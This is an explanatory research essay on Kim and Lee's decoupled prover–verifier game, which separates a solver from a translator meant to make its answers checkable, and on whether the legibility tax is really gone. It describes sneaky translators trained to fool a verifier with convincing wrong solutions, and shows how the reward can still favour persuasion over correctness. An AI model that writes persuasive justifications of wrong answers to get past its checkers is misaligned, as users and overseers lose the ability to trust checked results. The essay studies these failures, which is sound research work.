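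A closer match comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the exponent can be lowered to slightly below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof and strengthened the result, which they published in October 2026.

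Here a model was the solver and people were the translators, and their explanation improved on the original. The translators were experts in exactly this kind of problem, which helped. They could also reject the proof if it was wrong, which a translator trained to justify every answer could not do. 3SUM is also a favourable case because a mathematical result has a proof that others can check.

Neither the products nor the 3SUM proof measures the legibility tax, because neither shows how accurate the same model would be after training to write checkable solutions itself. The proof is also a single success that became known because it was right, so it doesn't show how often a good explainer would make a wrong proof look convincing.

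## The decoupled prover–verifier game

In February 2026, Kim and Lee, researchers at KAIST in South Korea, put the idea of a solver and a translator into practice. They call their method a decoupled prover–verifier game because it trains one model to answer correctly and another to make those answers checkable. The translated answers were almost exactly as accurate as the solver's own, and Kim and Lee concluded that the legibility tax was gone. But the system's design nearly guarantees that the accuracy will match, and matching accuracy doesn't show whether anyone can check the translations.

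### Taking correctness out of completeness

Kim and Lee separate correctness from completeness, which the 2024 definition combines. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to a problem x, and let v be 1 if the verifier accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it. They define three properties:

1. Correctness: for every problem x, the answer in π(x) is right.
2. Completeness: for every problem x, if the answer in π(x) is right, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
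3. Soundness: for every problem x and every possible solution z, if the answer in z is wrong, then v(x, z) = 0.

A prover is checkable if completeness and soundness both hold for some verifier. A prover that solves 57 problems out of 100 is therefore perfectly checkable if some verifier accepts those 57 solutions and rejects every wrong one. Oddly, a prover that is always wrong is complete, because it produces no correct solutions for the verifier to reject. Researchers who use this definition have to report accuracy separately, but they can fix the answers in advance and train only the explanations.

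Soundness remains very demanding because it covers every wrong solution anyone could write. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a later paper about people questioning a language model before accepting its claims, also requires soundness against every prover, but it averages the model's power to convince over problems. Experiments can only approximate soundness against every prover, because they test a verifier only against the attackers the researchers trained.

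### The solver, the translators and the verifier

The solver is Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. Kim and Lee trained it for correctness alone and then froze it. The translator starts as another copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles:

- The faithful translator reads the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working as a clear solution with the same answer.
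- The sneaky translator also reads the known right answer, and writes a convincing solution with a different one.

The verifier is Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. It reads the problem and a translation, but not the solver's own reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. A translator counts as "faithful" here if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it replaces all of the reasoning.

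In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier tries to classify both translators' solutions correctly. As in OpenAI's theorem, the reward puts playing the assigned role first and persuading the verifier second. But the faithful translator only has to agree with the solver, whereas OpenAI's helpful prover had to be right. When the solver is wrong, the theoretical reward therefore encourages the faithful translator to defend a wrong answer convincingly. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then tricking the verifier.

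### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee prove that the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader, exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and completeness and soundness both hold. The argument from equilibrium to these properties has three steps:

1. A perfect verifier would make no classification errors. The verifier chooses its strategy first, so at equilibrium it chooses one that makes no errors on the translators' solutions. It therefore accepts every right solution from the faithful translator, which is completeness.
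2. If any wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would earn more by writing it. At equilibrium no such solution exists, which is soundness.
3. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer to some problem, it would earn more by restoring it, whatever score the verifier gave. At equilibrium it therefore never changes an answer.

None of these steps addresses whether the translations are readable. The first step assumes a perfect verifier, as OpenAI's theorem does, and a verifier could be perfect by solving the problems itself. In Kim and Lee's library problem, where the correct total is 168 books, such a verifier can accept every solution that ends in 168 and reject all others. It is then complete and sound, but the faithful translator can write anything before "168", including gibberish or nothing.

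A different verifier might accept a solution only if it shows each step of the arithmetic. The faithful translator would then have to write out 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168 to earn the highest reward. This is also an equilibrium, and the one people want. The theorem applies to both equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee a readable proof.

A limit on the verifier's ability could rule out the first case. Kirchner and colleagues assume a verifier that cannot produce a solution without the prover's help, even with unlimited data. But they state this assumption in their description of the experiment, not in their theorem, and Kim and Lee's theorem has no such condition either.

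### Training, and a reward that still favours persuasion

Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of the grade-school collection, setting aside half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator. After training the solver, they sampled 16 of its solutions to each problem for translation.

They then ran eight rounds following OpenAI's pattern, restarting both models from their original weights each round. The verifier trained on translations from all the rounds so far, with the newest round counting for about half. A round of translator training ended early if the sneaky translator's average score overtook the faithful translator's on problems the solver had got right.

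The reward in these runs differs from the one in the theorem. For each problem and role, the translator wrote four solutions, and Kim and Lee rescaled the verifier's four scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the faithful role, a solution with rescaled score v′ earned

- −2 if its answer differed from the solver's;
- −2 if it kept the solver's answer but v′ was zero or below;
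- v′ if it kept the answer, v′ was above zero and the solver was right;
- −v′ if it kept the answer, v′ was above zero and the solver was wrong.

The last rule penalises a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, which the theoretical reward encourages. But the second rule works against it. Suppose that four translations all keep the solver's answer:

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
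|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.5 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the two least convincing translations do the least harm but earn the lowest rewards. The translation that is slightly more convincing than average earns the highest reward.

This is true of every such group, because with four solutions v′ can never exceed about 1.73. The penalty for being convincing is therefore always smaller than the penalty for being unconvincing. One can measure the overall push by multiplying each reward by its v′ and adding up the results. If the solver is wrong, the sum equals

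Σ v′(2 − v′), taken over the solutions with v′ above zero.

This is always positive, so training still moves the translator towards solutions that the verifier finds more convincing, even when the solver is wrong. If the solver is right, the minus sign becomes a plus. In the example the two sums are 1.7 and 5.1, so under Kim and Lee's rule the push towards persuasion is about a third as strong when the solver is wrong as when it is right.

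Giving the translator a reward of −v′ for every translation of a wrong answer, including the unconvincing ones, could reverse the incentive. But the translator's prompt doesn't include whether the solver was right, so this would help only if the translator could often detect the solver's mistakes itself. If it can't, and the solver is right with probability p, raising v′ by one point changes the expected reward by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive whenever the solver is right more than half the time, so the best policy is to make every translation convincing. The solver had also trained on the same 8,000 problems as the translator, so it was probably right more often on them than on new ones, and the translator would have seen relatively few mistakes.

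### The accuracy results

On 1,024 test problems, the solver's accuracy was 57.0%, up from 9.6% before training. Adding the translator lowered it to 56.9%, a difference of one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so it changed about two answers. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method reached only 22.3%.

Training was also stable. In the first two rounds, the ones Kim and Lee chart, the faithful translator soon preserved nearly every answer. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also report that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured over the eight rounds.

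The accuracy result follows almost entirely from the answer-faithfulness result. If a translator changes 0.2% of the answers, the system's accuracy can differ from the solver's by at most 0.2 percentage points. The system's accuracy therefore had to be between 56.8% and 57.2%, however clear or confusing the translations were. A translator that wrote only the solver's answer, such as "Answer: 168", would match the solver's accuracy exactly and have a legibility tax of zero.

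The trained translator could easily keep the solver's answer because it only had to copy it from the prompt. The prompt includes the solver's working and an instruction to use the same answer, and it ends with a template for the last line, with that answer already filled in.

### Where a cost could remain

Since a translator that copies answers can't lose accuracy, any cost has to appear in the verdicts: how many right answers the verifier accepts, and how many wrong ones it lets through. The table gives three invented pairs of rates for a solver that is right on 57 problems out of 100:

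| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted and right, per 100 problems | Accepted and wrong, per 100 problems | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 20% | 51 | 9 | 86% |
| 90% | 70% | 51 | 30 | 63% |
| 40% | 20% | 23 | 9 | 73% |

All three systems are 57% accurate, so their measured legibility tax is zero. But the second hardly helps users avoid wrong answers, and the third rejects most right answers. The third accepts 23 right answers, about as many as Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method got right in total.

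Kim and Lee do not report these rates. They chart the verifier's average score, which can rise because the translations are clearer or just more persuasive. Their verifier also gives a probability instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a pass mark. Half of its training solutions came from the sneaky translator and were meant to be wrong. If the solver was right on about 57% of the verifier's problems, only about 29% of the training solutions were right. The verifier may therefore score ordinary translations too low, and a pass mark of 50% could reject many right answers.

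Other experiments suggest that explanations can make judges more lenient without making them more discerning. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judge answers. Plausible explanations made them about 11 percentage points less likely to reject right answers, and less likely to reject wrong ones by a similar amount. On average, their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Explanations without specific content made the judges slightly stricter, so they were not simply rewarding the presence of text. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed their standard for accepting an answer.

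People can be misled too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of the AI answers shown to participants were wrong. Participants who saw only the solution judged 57.3% of the answers correct, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so they accepted about 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards led people to accept more answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when explanations only supported the answer, and lowest when they covered both merits and demerits. A faithful translator writes explanations that only support the answer, because it has to justify whatever the solver answered.

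Kim and Lee regret having no human judges and propose a human study as future work. Their evidence for better legibility is therefore their general description of the translations and the samples they print for one problem.

### The missing addition in the library problem

That problem is the one about library books, and the samples show how the solutions changed:

| Solution | Adds 42 and 126 | Answer |
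|---|---|---:|
| Trained solver | Yes | 168 |
| Faithful translator before training | Yes | 168 |
| Faithful translator, round 8 | No | 168 |
| Sneaky translator before training | Yes, then adds 42 again | 210 |
| Sneaky translator, round 8 | No | 126 |

The solver's own working was already easy to follow. The untrained translator kept all the solver's steps but padded them with remarks about identifying the given information. After eight rounds, the translation was much shorter, and Kim and Lee write that it "gets straight to the point", but it omitted the final addition.

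They also call the final sneaky solution sneakier than the first because it doesn't combine the numbers from its two steps. But the faithful solution from the same round doesn't combine them either, and the wrong answer, 126, follows from the shared working more naturally than the correct answer, 168, because 126 is the last number calculated. A judge who accepts an answer only if the solution derives it would reject the right solution, and would reject the wrong one only after noticing that the question asks for the total.

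The translator was instructed to explain every step in detail and make no logical leaps, so the omission goes against its prompt. But the reward depends on the verifier's score and the final answer, and doesn't require a complete derivation. If the verifier can add 42 and 126 itself, it can score the shorter solution just as highly. Earlier verifiers may also have learned to give lower scores to solutions that show a final addition, because sneaky solutions like the one that ended in 210 went wrong at that step.

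One sample isn't enough to tell how common such gaps are. Kim and Lee could easily find out by using a program to search all 1,024 translations for final answers that don't appear as the result of any calculation, then running the same check on the solver's working. If gaps were more common in the translations, training would have made the solutions easier to read but harder to check.

A translator is meant to make hard-to-follow working checkable, but the solver's working in this sample needed little translation. If the solver's other solutions were similar, the experiment didn't test the translator on the kind of text that OpenAI's correctness-only model produced late in training.

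### Whether the verifier was weak enough

The verifier has about a fifth as many parameters as the solver, but it may have been about as good at solving the problems. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2-1.5B a score of 58.5% on GSM8K, and the later *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model 46.9%. Kim and Lee's solver scored 57.0% on GSM8K-Aug after training. The test sets and prompts differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest a large gap in ability.

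The theorem allows a verifier that solves the problems itself. In OpenAI's experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Something similar could have happened here if the verifier judged the final answers more than the explanations.

Qwen2-1.5B probably could not solve most of the problems as verifier, because language models usually solve such problems by writing out their steps, and the verifier only produced a score. But it could use the intermediate results in the translation. In the library problem, the translation supplies 42 and 126, and the verifier only has to add them. A verifier that can do a little arithmetic can fill many small gaps of this kind itself, so the translator does not need to.

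Kim and Lee also briefly tried a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, which scores 36.5% on GSM8K according to *Qwen2 Technical Report*. They found only limited improvement in legibility. A weaker verifier should make it harder for the translator to rely on gaps, but it may also be too weak to learn to check solutions at all, as Kirchner and colleagues found with their smallest verifier.

One could test the trained verifier by giving it answers with no working. If it could still tell right answers from wrong ones, good verdicts on the translations would be weak evidence of their quality. One could also attach the answer 126 to a solution that correctly derives 168. A verifier that checks the solution should reject the answer because it contradicts the working, whereas one that ignores the working would judge the answer on its own.

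### The comparison with the 2024 method

The decoupled system scored almost 35 points higher than Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's method, but separating the two jobs may not explain the whole gap, because the decoupled system could also reason privately. Its solver wrote its working before the translator began. The single prover could reason only in the solution that the verifier read, and Kim and Lee suspect that this restriction was another main cause of the tax.

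The single prover also had the handicaps of OpenAI's helpful prover, such as weights that were reset every round, while the solver trained only for correctness and made eight passes through its problems. The translator's weights were also reset every round, but its prompt included the solver's finished work. The single prover's training stopped in round 4, while the translator's continued to round 8.

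Kim and Lee also changed other parts of OpenAI's procedure, which could have affected the result. They used a different learning algorithm and verifier loss, new prompts, and scores rescaled to a standard deviation of one. The 22.3% comes from one implementation on one small model, and some of the gap may be due to these changes rather than to decoupling.

Kim and Lee suggest that future work let the single prover reason privately. If its accuracy then rose from 22.3% to, say, 50%, the lack of private reasoning would account for most of the gap, and a second model could add little more accuracy.

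The decoupled system also uses more computing for each answer, because it writes both the working and the translation. If the two were equally long, it would generate twice as much text as the solver alone to reach the same accuracy, a tax of roughly 100% by Leike's measure of extra computing. Short translations like the one from round 8 would need less extra computing, and a baseline with private reasoning would need a similar amount.

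The models were old and small by 2026 standards. The 2024 *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a GSM8K score of 85.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the solver. Newer reasoning models also write much longer working, with false starts and second attempts, and the experiment doesn't show whether a translator could reduce that working to a complete proof.

### An experiment that would settle it

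To find out whether the cost is really gone, researchers would have to measure how well judges can tell right answers from wrong ones:

1. Train one solver for correctness, and collect equal numbers of its right and wrong solutions to new problems.
2. Prepare four versions of each solution with the same final answer: the answer alone, the solver's working, a translation by an untrained model, and a translation by a model trained in the decoupled game.
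3. Train a single model for checkability on the same problems, with private reasoning and a comparable training budget, and collect equal numbers of its right and wrong solutions.
4. Have people judge all five kinds of solution under a time limit, as in OpenAI's study, with no judge seeing the same problem twice. Give the same solutions to a verifier that took no part in the training and cannot solve the problems itself.
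5. Report separately how often the judges accept right and wrong solutions.

In the second step, the version with only the answer shows how much judges can work out for themselves. The version with the solver's working shows whether that working needed translating, and the untrained translator's version shows whether the game achieves more than a prompt that asks for a clear solution. All four versions have the same final answers, so differences in accuracy or problem difficulty cannot affect the comparison.

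The wrong translations should include the solver's ordinary mistakes, because those are what users would encounter. Sneaky translations need a separate test, since they measure how well the judges resist deliberate deception. A verifier might do well on one kind and badly on the other.

To distinguish clearer solutions from more lenient judges, researchers could calculate

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

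where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If judges accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, d′ is 0.84. If translation raises those rates to 90% and 67%, d′ is still 0.84, so the judges accept more answers but are no better at telling them apart. If the rates become 90% and 50%, d′ rises to 1.28, a real improvement.

Zhou and colleagues found that even weak verifiers reliably recognise right answers to easy problems, while on the hardest problems a stronger verifier hardly helps. The benefit of a good translation should therefore be easiest to see between those extremes, on problems that the judges can't solve quickly but whose solutions they can follow step by step.

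A study on this scale is feasible. Researchers need roughly 1,100 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in an acceptance rate of around 80%. Five kinds of solution, each divided into right and wrong, would take about 11,000 judgements, fewer than the nearly 16,000 that OpenAI collected. Repeated judgements by the same people or on the same problems would raise the number needed somewhat.

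The legibility tax would be gone if the translations kept the solver's accuracy and people could tell right from wrong in them at least as well as in the checkability-trained model's solutions. If people accepted more solutions, both right and wrong, or rejected many right ones because steps were missing, part of the tax would remain as errors in their judgments instead of in the solver's answers. ICLR lists Kim and Lee's paper for its 2026 conference, but as of early December nobody appears to have published a replication or a human study of their translations.
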